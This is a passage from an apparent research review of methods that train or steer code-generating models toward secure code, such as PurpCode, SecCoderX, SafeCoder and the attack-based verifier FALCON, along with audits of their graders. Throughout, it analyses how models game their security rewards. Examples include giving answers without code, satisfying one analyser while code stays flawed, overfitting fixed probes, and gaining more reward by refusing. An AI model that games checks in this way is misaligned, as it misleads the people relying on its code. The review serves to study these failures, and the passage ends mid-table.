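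Other mixed rewards have a similar gap. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, describes one called S-GRPO, which adds up scores for compiling, passing static analysis and correct formatting. According to the survey, this mixture makes the reward harder to game. It rules out code that won't compile, but a program can compile, be correctly formatted, pass the analyser and still not work as intended.

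### Learning the rules before the rewards

In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) trained larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, against Amazon's commercial analyser CodeGuru, which has 131 documented detectors for Python. They entered the work in an Amazon competition in which some university teams defended coding models and others attacked them, so the models also had to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks.

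Training had two stages. In the first, rule learning, the model received each prompt together with the security rules that applied to it. For a program that loads a YAML configuration file, for example, the rules recommend `yaml.safe_load` over the riskier `yaml.load`. The model reasoned through the rules and wrote eight answers, and the team kept one that passed every check. The team then fine-tuned the model on the kept answers, leaving the task-specific rules out of the prompts so that the model had to recall them. Skipping this stage didn't work in a preliminary experiment because the untrained model's security reasoning wasn't good enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

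The second stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO on about 143,000 prompts. About 78,000 were coding tasks designed to draw out a flaw, and CodeGuru checked the answers. Another 46,000 were ordinary coding tasks with unit tests. The rest were malicious requests and basic security questions, with language models judging the answers. An answer received a reward of 1 if it passed every check for its kind of prompt, and 0 otherwise.

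As in the early REAL runs, the model learned to give answers without code, which are always secure. Liu and colleagues therefore gave the full reward on security tasks only to answers that contained code and passed the analyser, and gave 0.8 to refusals without code. They argued that refusals should get some reward because some requests should be refused and refusing is better than writing vulnerable code. This is risky in theory, because a model whose code would pass CodeGuru less than 80% of the time gets more reward on average by refusing.

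The 14B model did not become more likely to refuse harmless requests, probably because refusing an ordinary coding task earned no reward. On 589 harmless requests that mention risky-sounding techniques, it gave a secure answer to 83.9% before training and 97.3% after. It also kept its general ability, even though the reward for the security tasks did not require the code to work. On two standard sets of short programming tasks, its score rose from 79.9% to 82.4% on one and fell from 68.5% to 66.4% on the other.

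The security results depend a lot on the grader. The first three rows below show the share of answers that were secure, and the last shows the share that were both functional and secure. Each cell lists the scores before training, after rule learning and after reinforcement learning.

| Test | Grader | 14B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval | CodeGuru | 64.9 → 68.2 → 76.6 | 64.8 → 68.5 → 80.8 |
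| Red-team prompts | CodeGuru | 47.9 → 59.1 → 79.3 | 45.8 → 63.2 → 77.6 |
| CodeLMSec | CodeQL | 39.6 → 54.7 → 98.4 | 29.2 → 71.4 → 94.8 |
| CWEval, Python tasks | mainly tests that run the code | 48.0 → 52.0 → 52.0 | 40.0 → 40.0 → 48.0 |

CodeGuru supplied the reward, so the first two rows have the same weakness as REAL's results. They also overstate PurpCode's advantage over other companies' models. On the red-team prompts, the 32B model beat Claude Sonnet 4 by 77.6% to 57.3%, but there is no sign that Claude was trained to satisfy CodeGuru.

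The CodeLMSec row is better evidence, and the gains there are larger than under CodeGuru, so the models learned more than tricks against one product. The two analysers overlap only partly. Liu and colleagues ran both on answers from four other models and found that they flagged similar shares of the code, but their lists of the ten most common types of flaw had only three in common. CodeQL's most frequent finding was a warning about a variable, with little bearing on security. CodeGuru found examples of 11 of the 25 weaknesses that MITRE, the organisation behind the CWE list, ranks as most dangerous, while CodeQL found examples of 4.

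Both tools still judge code without running it. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) explains that a program fails CWEval's security check only if it behaves insecurely when attacked, not if it merely resembles a vulnerable pattern. The gains nearly disappear on this benchmark. The Python scores all move in steps of 4 points, which suggests 25 tasks. If so, reinforcement learning added two solved tasks at 32B and none at 14B. A test with so few tasks could easily miss a moderate improvement, and CWEval is also harder because the code has to work. But a near-perfect CodeQL score doesn't guarantee usable, secure code. SafeCoder, an earlier fine-tuning method in the same comparison, scored 97.9% on CodeLMSec but only 20% on CWEval, where the untrained model had scored 48%.

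The analyser influenced the training prompts and the red-teaming as well as the reward. To create the security tasks, the team collected 91,974 pieces of code, kept the 7,288 whose flaws an analyser could confirm, and turned those into prompts. A flaw that no rule covers therefore had little chance of entering the training data. Five university teams wrote the red-team prompts, 1,000 of which targeted an 8B version of PurpCode. The competition rewarded them for answers that failed the official checks, which for insecure code meant answers that CodeGuru flagged, so they had no reason to look for vulnerable code that CodeGuru would miss. The model was also told, in both training and testing, that static analysers would check its code.

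The 32B model showed some sign of learning beyond Python, the language around which the team built its security tasks. Its CyberSecEval scores rose in every other language tested, from 48.5% to 83.0% in Java and from 56.4% to 66.1% in C. The gain in C may have been smaller because C programs are prone to memory errors that hardly arise in Python.

### A learned detector as the reward

In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) argue that static analysers are a poor source of rewards because they cover a fixed list of flaws, many need code that compiles, and they are slow when training produces thousands of programs per step. Liu and colleagues partly solved the speed problem by sending programs to CodeGuru in batches, which let them check thousands in under a minute. The other two problems remain. Wu and colleagues'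 method, SecCoderX, replaces the analyser with a learned detector.

The detector is an 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4.1 wrote explanations for programs with known labels, covering what the code does, which flaws are plausible and whether each one is present. The team fine-tuned the detector on these explanations and then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts. To create the coding tasks, the team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro real vulnerable snippets, and it proposed projects in which such code might occur and wrote requests likely to bring out the same flaw. This produced 24,000 prompts covering 24 types of flaw and five languages.

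Each prompt has a label for its intended flaw, and the detector checks the answer for that flaw. This makes the detector more accurate, but a program that avoids the intended flaw can earn the full security reward even if it contains a different one.

Averaged over four benchmarks, 59% of the programs that the detector flagged were flawed (its precision), and it flagged 81% of the flawed programs (its recall). This was slightly better overall than GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the signal is still very noisy. If half the test programs were flawed, these figures imply that the detector also flagged about 56% of the sound ones. On PrimeVul, the hardest benchmark, its precision was only 50%, so on the same assumption it flagged sound programs about as often as flawed ones. Its precision was highest on R2Vul, the dataset used in its last stage of training.

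Wu and colleagues had no unit tests for their 24,000 prompts. To discourage empty or gutted code, they compared each answer with one that the model had written to the same prompt before training. The reward is

$$r = r_{\text{fmt}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}}\,r_{\text{len}}\,(1 + r_{\text{ast}})$$

The format term $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 if the code is properly marked as code. The security term $r_{\text{vul}}$ is 2 if the detector finds nothing and 0 otherwise. The length term $r_{\text{len}}$ is 1 if the new program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the old one, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 if it is more than 50% shorter or longer. The last term, $r_{\text{ast}}$, measures how similar the two programs are in structure, on a scale from 0 to 1.

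A program that passes the detector, is about as long as the old one and has a structural similarity of 0.8 to it scores 1 + 2 + 1 + 3.6 = 7.6. A flawed program of the same length scores 2 if the detector flags it. An empty answer passes the detector but scores −3, so writing nothing now scores lower than writing vulnerable code. The best strategy is to make a small change to the old program so that the detector no longer flags it.

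This remedy rewards resemblance to an earlier answer, so if that answer didn't work, the reward favours leaving it broken. A small edit that changes the detector's verdict but leaves the flaw in place also scores as well as a real repair of the same size.

The gains are modest, but the detector had no part in grading them. Each benchmark used its own security check, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the code met the request on CyberSecEval, which has no unit tests. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of secure programs rose from 61.5% to 69.4% on CyberSecEval and from 33.6% to 38.7% on CWEval, where it wrote secure code for six more of the 119 tasks. Functionality on CWEval fell from 60.2% to 56.1%, but the team's combined measure, which weights each secure program by how well it works, rose from 32.9% to 34.3%. On the same benchmark, the 3B model produced eleven more secure programs. The older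 CodeLlama-7B produced one more, and its combined score fell slightly.

The abstract reports a relative improvement of about 10% in the combined measure. For the 7B model, the average over both benchmarks rose from 32.5% to 35.8%. This is more persuasive evidence of safer code than REAL's larger jump from 11% to 62%, because it can't come from the model learning to satisfy its own grader.

The team also trained versions of the 7B model, each with one part of the reward removed. Without the detector's verdict, the average share of secure programs fell from 54.0% to 48.1%, close to the untrained model's 47.6%, so the detector seems responsible for the gain despite its false alarms. Dropping the length term reduced security almost as much, perhaps because the model's answers then differed too much from its old ones for it to find local repairs. Dropping the structure term raised security by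 2 points but lowered functionality by 5.6. Dropping either the structure term or the format term raised the combined score by about half a point, so the full formula isn't clearly the best.

### Rewards for individual tokens

In all the runs so far, the finder's verdict applies to a whole program, although the flaw may lie in a single line. Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, tried to give more precise feedback. Their method, SRCode, uses a teacher model as the finder. The teacher marks the tokens (words or pieces of words) that implement a protection, such as a bounds check, and decides whether the program as a whole is flawed. The reward for token $t_j$ in a program of $L$ tokens is

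$$r(t_j) = r_{\text{orig}}(t_j) + \alpha\,[t_j \text{ is protective}] + \frac{r_{\text{global}}}{L}\,[\text{the program is flawed}]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not. The first term comes from a general reward model, $\alpha$ is a fixed bonus, and $r_{\text{global}}$ is a negative number that depends on the number and severity of the flaws. Before this stage, the team fine-tuned the models on finding and repairing flaws. The whole dataset had 2,500 tasks.

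Qwen2.5-Coder-7B improved on every security benchmark. Its score on CodeLMSec rose from 75.9% to 88.7%, although this test isn't fully independent, because the team had also used CodeQL to check the repaired code in its training data. On the C and C++ part of CWEval, the share of programs that were both functional and secure rose from 28.9% to 38.5%, which would be a gain of five tasks if the test has 52, as the scores suggest. PurpCode's 14B model scored 25.0% on the same tasks, lower than the 7B model before its security training, so PurpCode's Python-centred training seems to have helped little with C and C++.

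Quan and colleagues credit the token-level rewards for the improvement. Fine-tuning alone reached 32.7% on those C and C++ tasks. Adding reinforcement learning lowered this to 30.8% without token-level rewards and raised it to 38.5% with them. But the token-level rewards also carry the teacher's security verdict, and the team describes ordinary reinforcement learning as lacking an explicit security objective. This comparison therefore can't establish whether the precision of the feedback helped or whether any security feedback would have had the same effect. Separating the two would require another run that gives the teacher's verdict as a single score for the whole program.

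In another comparison run, reinforcement learning without fine-tuning or token-level rewards raised the CodeLMSec score from 75.9% to 84.5%, while the C and C++ score on CWEval fell from 28.9% to 26.9%, a difference of about one task. Evidently, a model's code can score much better under a static analyser without doing any better in tests that attack it.

### Measuring evasion directly

Tests that run the code can show whether a trained model writes fewer flawed programs, but not whether its remaining flaws have become harder for the training finder to detect. A small gain on CWEval might mean that the model learned to get past the finder, or that it learned real fixes for flaws that CWEval seldom tests. Telling these apart requires the kind of check that Gupta and Joshi recommend, which here means measuring the share of the model's flawed programs that the finder catches before and after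 training. CWEval could supply those programs, since any program that fails its attack tests is known to be vulnerable.

These experiments are also limited in scale. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks involve writing a short program or a single function. Wu and colleagues conclude that models can already write secure code and mainly need a reward that brings this ability out. If they are right, stronger models should gain more from such training. But stronger models may also be better at finding insecure programs that the analyser or detector passes, and results from a 7B model are weak evidence about which effect would be larger.

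## Experiments that use a finder to select training data or answers

A finder can influence a model's code without supplying a reward. Besides filtering, a team can pair each flawed program with a fixed version and train the model to favour the fixed one. The team can also leave the model unchanged and have the finder rank several answers to each request. As with filtering, the finder's errors carry over into the programs or answers it selects.

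### Pairs of flawed and fixed programs

SVEN, an early and influential method, relied on people to choose its training data. He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, started from public collections of security fixes on GitHub, where the version before a fix serves as the flawed program and the version after it as the safe one. Many of the collected changes were not security fixes. One collection included a change because its description contained words such as "path" and "fix", but the change only renamed a directory. He and Vechev inspected the changes by hand and kept 803 pairs, covering nine types of flaw. When they trained on an unchecked set about 19 times larger, both security and functionality were worse.

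SVEN steers a model towards safe code with a prefix, a short series of learned numbers that the model processes before the prompt, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Training applies the security goal only to the code that a fix changed, and elsewhere penalises predictions that differ from the original model's. With the prefix, the share of secure programs from CodeGen, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, rose from 59.1% to 92.3%. CodeQL graded these programs but was not used to choose the training data, so the data were not biased towards flaws that CodeQL can detect. However, the score excludes programs that would not compile, and the model's success rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, fell from 14.0% to 11.7%.

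SafeCoder replaced the manual check with CodeQL. He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, searched 145 million GitHub changes by keyword, which left 150,000 candidates. CodeQL could analyse 25,000 of them. The team kept a change only if CodeQL found a type of flaw before it and none of that type afterwards, and 1,211 changes qualified. After rebalancing and cleaning, 465 pairs remained, covering 23 types of flaw in six languages. In one pair, the flawed program creates a 1,024-bit encryption key and the fixed program creates a 2,048-bit one.

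The team added SVEN's pairs and mixed in ordinary instruction-following examples. Training made the security-related tokens of the fixed programs more likely and those of the flawed programs less likely. After this training, 91.2% of CodeLlama-7B's programs were secure, compared with 66.6% after ordinary instruction training alone. But CodeQL was again the grader, and the team had adapted 42 of the 60 test tasks from examples in CodeQL's repository. As with SVEN, the percentages exclude programs that would not compile.

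CodeQL's coverage also limits what a model can learn from the pairs. On types of flaw outside the training data, He and colleagues found no consistent gain. Mistral-7B improved from 57.7% to 67.4%, StarCoder-1B fell from 61.4% to 57.4%, and two other models barely changed. SVEN had done better on this test, rising from 53.4% to 77.1% on four new types of flaw and from 49.1% to 57.3% on 13 others.

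Real fixes are scarce, so later methods generate their own. *ProSec* (2024) describes a method that creates coding scenarios likely to expose a particular model's flaws, fixes the resulting code and trains the model to prefer the fixed version. Its dataset is seven times the size of SafeCoder's. HexaCoder (2024) also uses synthetic data, generated with guidance from an automated "oracle", but the independent tests below don't include it.

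PromSec improves the prompt instead of the model. GPT-3.5 writes a program. If a finder reports flaws, a separate network repairs the program, and the system derives a better prompt from the repaired version. The cycle repeats until the finder reports no flaws or the system reaches a set number of rounds. According to *PromSec* (2024), the improved prompts also work for other models, languages and types of flaw. The paper measured security with two static analysers, Bandit for Python and SpotBugs for Java.

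### Ranking several answers

Ranking works best with a finer score than pass or fail. Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026), in *SecCodePRM*, trained a 7B model to score a program step by step while another model is still writing it. A step is roughly a block of code between blank lines. The training labels come from CodeQL or human experts. In a pair of flawed and fixed programs, the steps that the fix changed count as vulnerable and everything else as secure. The score for step $t$ is

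$$r_t = P(\text{secure}) - P(\text{vulnerable})$$

which lies between −1 and 1. The method then combines these scores into one for the whole program, giving the most weight to the worst steps, since one unsafe line can be enough for an attacker. Yu and colleagues left out two datasets in which the vulnerable programs were around three times as long as the secure ones, because a model could have learned to judge by length.

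In the main test, a model wrote 20 candidates for each CWEval task and the ranker picked one. When candidates were ranked by the 7B generator's own probabilities, the pick was both functional and secure on 32.7% of tasks. A general reward model with no security training raised this to 38.7%, and SecCodePRM raised it to 42.9%. With a 30B generator, the figures were 41.6%, 47.9% and 54.6%. These are large gains under tests that run the code, but roughly half of each came from picking better code in general. The picks also worked more often, on 78% of tasks with the 30B generator, up from 67%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the secure code in the training data was also better code in other ways.

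SecCodePRM is a mediocre detector of flaws in unfinished code. On one dataset, it caught 56% of the vulnerable steps, and fewer than half of its alarms were correct. That can be enough for ranking, which only requires better candidates to score higher than worse ones on average, but the results depend heavily on how the step scores are combined. On SVEN's test tasks, with ten candidates each and CodeQL as grader, different formulas picked a secure program between 62% and 85% of the time. Random choice did so about 75% of the time, and a perfect ranker would have reached 92%.

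### Changing the grader

Wu and colleagues also tested SafeCoder and ProSec on CWEval and on CyberSecEval, which applies static rules to the code. Their own method uses a learned detector as a reward. The last column below approximates the share of working code that is secure. It is calculated from their figures by dividing the score for code that is both secure and working by the score for working code. All figures are percentages.

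| Model | Training | Secure on CyberSecEval | Secure on CWEval | Works on CWEval | Working code that is secure on CWEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | none added | 64.5 | 23.5 | 42.5 | 45 |
| | SafeCoder | 79.1 | 21.0 | 35.9 | 43 |
| | ProSec | 77.0 | 16.0 | 27.4 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | none added | 62.4 | 32.8 | 59.1 | 51 |
| | SafeCoder | 70.2 | 18.6 | 39.7 | 41 |
| | ProSec | 71.7 | 14.6 | 24.4 | 48 |
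| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | none added | 61.5 | 33.6 | 60.2 | 55 |
| | SafeCoder | 67.9 | 19.5 | 41.3 | 39 |
| | ProSec | 69.3 | 27.4 | 48.6 | 51 |

All six trained models look safer than the original under static rules but less safe when tests run the code. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with SafeCoder.

Broken code explains much of this, because it often passes static rules but CWEval rarely counts it as secure. For ProSec on the 7B model, broken code explains most of the fall, since the share of working code that is secure fell only from 55% to 51%. For SafeCoder, that share fell to 39%. If it had stayed at 55%, the combined score would have fallen from 32.9% to 22.6% instead of 16.0%. Broken code therefore accounts for about three-fifths of SafeCoder's loss, and less secure working programs account for the rest.

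This doesn't prove that SafeCoder taught the models to get past static rules, because it may simply have made the newer models worse at programming. He and colleagues had warned that their method didn't cover models that were already instruction-tuned, which is the kind Wu and colleagues used. On a stricter version of HumanEval, SafeCoder raised CodeLlama's score from 26.0% to 34.9% but lowered the 7B Qwen model's from 79.9% to 62.1%. CodeLlama is also the model for which the secure share of working code hardly changed.

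ProSec's result on the 7B model is also less reliable because Wu and colleagues had to retrain that version themselves, with data made for CodeLlama. But ProSec did even worse on the 3B model, which they didn't have to retrain. The two benchmarks use different tasks as well as different graders, so a cleaner test would give the same programs to several graders.

### An audit with several graders

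Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*. They used CodeSecEval, a benchmark of 180 Python tasks with unit tests that check functionality and security. They also assessed each program with CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o. The figures below are percentages of 670 expected outputs, ten for each of 67 code-completion tasks.

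| Method | Passes CodeQL | Passes Bandit | Passes GPT-4o | Passes unit tests | Does not work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3 | 61.2 | 7.0 | 5.8 | 46.0 |
| SafeCoder | 64.8 | 54.6 | 10.1 | 3.0 | 37.0 |
| PromSec | 98.5 | 80.7 | 20.6 | 13.3 | 60.0 |

Tessa and colleagues conclude that static analysers overstate security by a factor of 7 to 21. The comparison is slightly unfair because CodeQL judges only security, while the unit tests also require the program to work. The result is still a good reason not to treat a clean CodeQL report as a sign that code is both usable and secure.

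They also say that 37% to 60% of the "secure" outputs didn't work, but those are percentages of all expected outputs, so the true figures are probably higher. Even if every program that CodeQL flagged was also broken, the share of programs that passed CodeQL but didn't work was at least 44% for SafeCoder, 50% for SVEN and 59% for PromSec.

One PromSec program was supposed to read data from a web request, but it treated the request as the wrong kind of object and crashed. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all passed it. Another generated a secure encryption key but failed the tests because it didn't define the function the task required, a mistake a developer could fix in a minute.

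The audit can't show that the three methods caused these failures, because it has no results for the same models without the methods. Some of the models were weak to begin with. SVEN, for example, was applied to CodeGen, whose 2.7B version solves only 14% of HumanEval tasks on its first attempt without SVEN.

Tessa and colleagues then reworded the comments and other text around the tasks, changing their tone, detail and advice, among other things. Under each method's original grader, the worst rewording lowered SVEN's score by 13 points from 93.7%, and SafeCoder's by 8 points from 89.0%. When He and Vechev had earlier reworded prompts for SVEN, they found no drop, but they tested only one SQL injection task. PromSec's score, which came only from Bandit, rose under every rewording, from 88% to as much as 98%. Tessa and colleagues think the harder inputs led to more rounds of repair. On the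 unit tests, two of the rewordings raised the share of PromSec programs that didn't work from 60% to 71% and 76%.

The audit's main result is that only 3% to 17% of outputs were both secure and functional under reworded prompts. Under its stated rule, a program counts only if every grader passes it. This is strict because a single false alarm can reject a sound program.

But the published rates can't come from that rule. With the original prompts, SafeCoder's published combined rate is 10.2%, but it scores only 3.0% on the unit tests alone, and adding graders can't raise a score. The combined rates for SVEN and SafeCoder almost exactly match GPT-4o's, so the calculation seems to have left out the unit tests. With reworded prompts, the unit tests alone give lower rates, between 1.3% and 4.8%.

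### Whether selection is safer than reward

PurpCode comes closest to directly comparing filtering with reward, because Liu and colleagues used CodeGuru first as a filter and then as a reward. The reward stage raised the 14B model's CodeQL score much more than the filter stage did, but the filter stage raised the 32B model's score more. Neither stage seems to have helped either model solve more than two additional CWEval tasks. Because the filter stage always came first, its gains may have been the easiest ones to make.

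In Wu and colleagues' comparison, training on selected data did worse than training with a reward. On CWEval, the 7B model's combined score fell to 16.0% with SafeCoder and 25.0% with ProSec, but rose slightly with Wu and colleagues' reinforcement learning. However, their reward also kept each answer close to the model's earlier code, which probably protected the model's ability to program. This could explain the difference just as well as the choice between selected data and a reward.

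Ranking has the best record of the selection methods in tests that run the code. It also carries less risk in principle, because it picks from answers the model would have written anyway and doesn't change the weights. A bad ranker therefore can't train the model to write worse code, though it can still pick worse answers than random choice would.

This protection weakens when selection repeats and each round builds on the finder's last report. PromSec, which also leaves the model's weights unchanged, had the widest gap in the audit, with 98.5% of its programs passing CodeQL and 13.3% passing the unit tests. A single round of selection therefore looks safer than a reward, mainly because it optimizes the code less heavily against the finder. To confirm this, an experiment would need to use the same finder for selection and as a reward, on the same model and tasks, then attack the resulting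 code.

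## Experiments that run attacks on the generated code

Le and colleagues come closest to that experiment. Their finder, FALCON, attacks a program by running it. They used it in a repair loop and as a training reward, and both times they graded the resulting code with attack tests withheld from FALCON. They also tested other finders the same way, which makes this the most direct published test of whether code that passes a finder is safer. But they ran the loop and the reward on different models and tasks, so the results can't show which use produces safer code.

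### How FALCON works

In FALCON, a language model acts as the attacker and writes probes, and a separate verifier decides whether those probes exposed a flaw. The attacker receives the task description, the new code and a list of the functions and classes that the code changes. It writes five to ten probes for each function or class and is instructed not to state how the program should respond. It has no access to the benchmark's tests.

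Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a file name and returns that file from an uploads folder. In a path traversal attack, the name points outside the folder, so the function returns a file that the user should not see. The attacker writes a script that plants a file containing a distinctive marker outside the uploads folder. The script then calls the function with a name that points to the planted file and prints the result.

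Before running the script, FALCON checks whether it fakes the attack. It would discard a script that replaced the function with one of its own, or one that opened the planted file itself and printed the marker as if the function had leaked it. A script that passes runs in a sandbox, a sealed environment where it can do no harm. FALCON records the input, the returned value, any errors and side effects, and the chain of function calls. It uses the chain to confirm that the script called the function and that the function read the file.

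The verifier looks at the record only at this point. The program didn't crash, but the function returned a marker from outside the permitted folder, and one of the verifier's rules counts that as insecure. In a repair loop, the coding model then receives the script, the record and the reason the program was judged insecure. It might add a check that the final path is inside the uploads folder, so that the same script would get an error instead of the marker.

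The verifier has three stages. The first looks for crashes caused by memory errors. The second applies 21 hand-written rules, which cover 33 CWE entries and fire only on visible effects. If no rule fires and the record isn't plainly harmless, a language model judges the record without seeing the code. The crash check alone recognised 68% of CWEval's own attacks that succeeded. Adding the rules raised this to 97%, and adding the language model raised it to over 99%. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the full verifier cost about a fourteenth as much as having the model read every program.

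The check on the call chain accounts for most of the probes that FALCON discards. In the SusVibes trials, FALCON discarded 2.05% of 24,515 probes before running them and another 9.35% afterwards, for example because a script never reached the function it was meant to attack. If FALCON had counted those scripts as failed attacks, it would have credited programs with surviving attacks that never took place.

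### Four signals in a repair loop

The repair experiment used the 119 tasks of CWEval. GPT-5.4-mini wrote a program for each task and revised it for up to five rounds, guided by one of four signals. The first was FALCON, with GPT-5.4-mini also acting as attacker and judge. The second was CodeQL. The third was a language model's judgment of the source code against a list of security criteria. The fourth came from an attacker that wrote complete security tests, including the expected outputs, and a program failed if its output didn't match them.

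The table compares the rise in the share of programs that each signal classified as secure with the rise in the functional-and-secure rate under CWEval's hidden tests. Both rises are measured in percentage points from the first round to the fifth.

| Signal | Reported gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 |
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| Model judging source code | +16.0 | 0.0 |
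| Attacker that also sets the expected answers | +11.8 | −1.7 |

With FALCON, the held-out rate rose from 61.34% to 86.55%, a gain of 30 tasks, 24 of which came from the first revision. The rate rose in all five programming languages.

The model judge approved 19 more programs at the end than at the start, but the same number passed the hidden tests. Passes rose by six in Python and fell by four in C++ and two in Go. The judge may therefore have helped in Python and done harm in C++ and Go, although differences of a few tasks could be due to chance.

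Evasion is only one possible explanation for the gap. The hidden tests also require the program to work, so a revision that fixes a vulnerability but breaks a feature fails. False alarms can cause such revisions. In the separate accuracy test, GPT-5.2 flagged half of the sound programs when it judged source code, and a coding model that keeps revising sound programs will eventually damage some of them. Le and colleagues call the pattern consistent with overoptimisation, and these figures support little more than that.

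The attacker-only result is more informative because the method was so similar to FALCON. Both used a model to devise attacks and ran the code, but they differed in what determined whether a program had failed. Running the code is evidently not enough if the test is wrong. When the attacker also had to supply the correct answers, the loop pushed programs towards the attacker's mistakes, and the number of working and secure Go programs fell from nine to six.

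Over five rounds of revision, CodeQL's verdicts improved a little and results on the hidden tests improved slightly more, so GPT-5.4-mini did not learn to evade CodeQL. The gains were small because CodeQL found few flaws to repair.

The grader, CWEval, suits FALCON better than the other signals because both run attacks and count a flaw only when an attack triggers it. Repairing a real flaw that CodeQL reported would earn no credit if none of CWEval's attacks triggered it. This could explain part of FALCON's lead, but it is unlikely to explain all 30 tasks.

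FALCON helped other models by similar amounts. On SecCodeBench-V2, a benchmark of 98 tasks that mostly come from real vulnerabilities, it raised the functional-and-secure rate of three GPT-5.4 models by 22.5 to 24.0 points. With FALCON, the smallest of them, GPT-5.4-nano, scored 77.3% on CWEval, more than Claude Opus 4.8 scored in a single attempt without repair.

The gains are smaller in real software projects. On SusVibes, repair with FALCON raised the share of tasks that met the security criterion by 3 to 5 percentage points for each of four models, averaged over three coding tools. GPT-5.4's share rose from 20.25% to 25.27%. Reference solutions change an average of 172 lines in SusVibes, compared with 10 in CWEval, so an attacker has far more code to search and is more likely to miss the vulnerability. Three-quarters of the tasks still failed after up to five rounds of attack and repair.

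### FALCON as a reward

For the training runs, Le and colleagues used SecCodePLT+, the larger of Yao and colleagues' task sets, with 655 tasks for training and 164 for testing. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder at 3 and 7 billion parameters with GRPO. Half of the reward always came from unit tests, and the other half came from one of six security rewards. Two of these were REAL's data-flow detector and the step-by-step scorer SecCodePRM, both used in earlier experiments. The third was FALCON, and the other three each averaged the scores from a different pair of these methods.

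The table gives the functional-and-secure rate on the test tasks, in per cent. The benchmark's own unit and safety tests graded the code, and no security reward had access to them. Each configuration ran with three random seeds.

| Security reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| REAL | 38.75 | 57.13 |
| SecCodePRM | 29.46 | 54.50 |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.01 | 56.89 |
| FALCON | 49.27 | 68.70 |
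| FALCON and REAL | 57.25 | 70.87 |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 51.95 | 77.26 |

At each size, all six models learned to earn more of the reward they were trained on, so the training curves alone didn't show which models were producing safer code. At 3B, the held-out rate under REAL and under SecCodePRM eventually fell while the reward was still rising, similar to the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured against their "gold" reward model. The effect was less clear at 7B.

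These runs also help show how much of REAL's improvement was genuine, which Yao and colleagues' results left open. They had reported that 62% of the 7B model's programs worked and were also clean according to the team's own detector. Under the safety tests, the retrained model scored 57%. Only 30% of the untrained model's programs had worked at all, so at most 30% could have been both functional and secure. If both teams started from the same version of the model, REAL produced a large genuine gain at this size, although part of it came from better programming rather than better security.

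SecCodePRM was the worst of the six rewards at both sizes, although it had ranked finished programs well. This supports the view that using a finder as a reward exploits its errors more heavily than using it for one round of selection, but only weakly, since the models and tasks were different.

Pairing REAL with SecCodePRM gave slightly lower scores than REAL alone, so two finders that only read the code did not correct each other's errors. Adding FALCON to either one gave better results than any single reward, probably because FALCON makes different kinds of errors. It gives full marks to any program that its probes fail to break, including flawed ones, and a finder that reads the code can still identify some of the flawed ones. FALCON, in turn, lowers the score of code that looks clean but fails under attack. The best partner for FALCON changed from REAL at 3B to SecCodePRM at 7B, so the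 ranking of the pairs may not mean much.

The models trained with FALCON also stayed closer to the starting model, as measured by KL divergence. All the runs used the same very small penalty for moving away from it ($\beta = 0.001$), so the difference probably comes from the rewards.

FALCON's reward uses the crash check and the fixed rules but not the language-model judge. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives a further reason to leave out such a judge. While training a model to reproduce known bugs, its developers found that a language-model judge gave different verdicts on the same attack in different runs. They instead accepted an attack only if the crash matched the known bug in type and location, which a simple text comparison can check with the same result every time.

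### Fixed probes and narrow tests

Le and colleagues prepared the probes in advance because writing new ones for every answer would have taken a lot of compute. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, generated one set of probes for each training task from the untrained model's solutions, and these sets stayed fixed throughout training. Training made 50 passes over the tasks with eight answers each time, so the same few probes tested about 400 programs per task.

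This lets the model specialise in passing the probes. A program that blocks only the inputs in its probes earns the same security reward as one that removes the flaw. The probes also suit the code the model wrote at the start and may miss the weak points of the code it writes later. Le and colleagues warn of this and suggest regenerating the probes from time to time. In *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026), where the trained model reviews code instead of writing it, most of the gain disappeared when the attacker stopped adapting.

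The held-out results show that specialisation did not cancel the benefit in this experiment. But the test tasks came from the same benchmark as the training tasks, and that benchmark covers 17 types of flaw. A model that learned to avoid only those types would score well even if its other code were as insecure as before. A stricter test would use a different benchmark, with types of flaw that the probes never targeted.

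The hand-written rules also limit training, because a successful attack brings no penalty unless it causes a memory crash or matches one of the 21 rules. Le and colleagues wrote the rules from the official descriptions of the flaws and say they did not tune them on any benchmark. But the 33 CWE entries covered are fewer than half of the 77 in SusVibes, and it is hard to write general rules for flaws that depend on what a particular program is supposed to allow.

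The experiments also used 3B and 7B models, which are far smaller than those that write most AI-generated code in late 2026. A stronger model might gain more from a good reward because it already knows more defences, but it might also be better at finding code that satisfies a fixed set of probes. Tests at two sizes can't separate these possibilities, though FALCON's lead over REAL was similar at both (10.5 and 11.6 points).

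Le and colleagues could also have included the safety-test reward from Yao and colleagues' experiments. That comparison would have shown how close a small model's probes come to tests written for the purpose.

### Attacker strength and probe budget

A verifier can only judge the attacks it receives, so Le and colleagues tested how much the attacker matters. They had four models attack programs that GPT-5.4 had written for CWEval, asked each model for different numbers of probes, and measured the percentage of the 119 tasks on which the verifier flagged at least one probe.

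| Attacker | 1 probe | 2–5 probes | 5–10 probes | 10–20 probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
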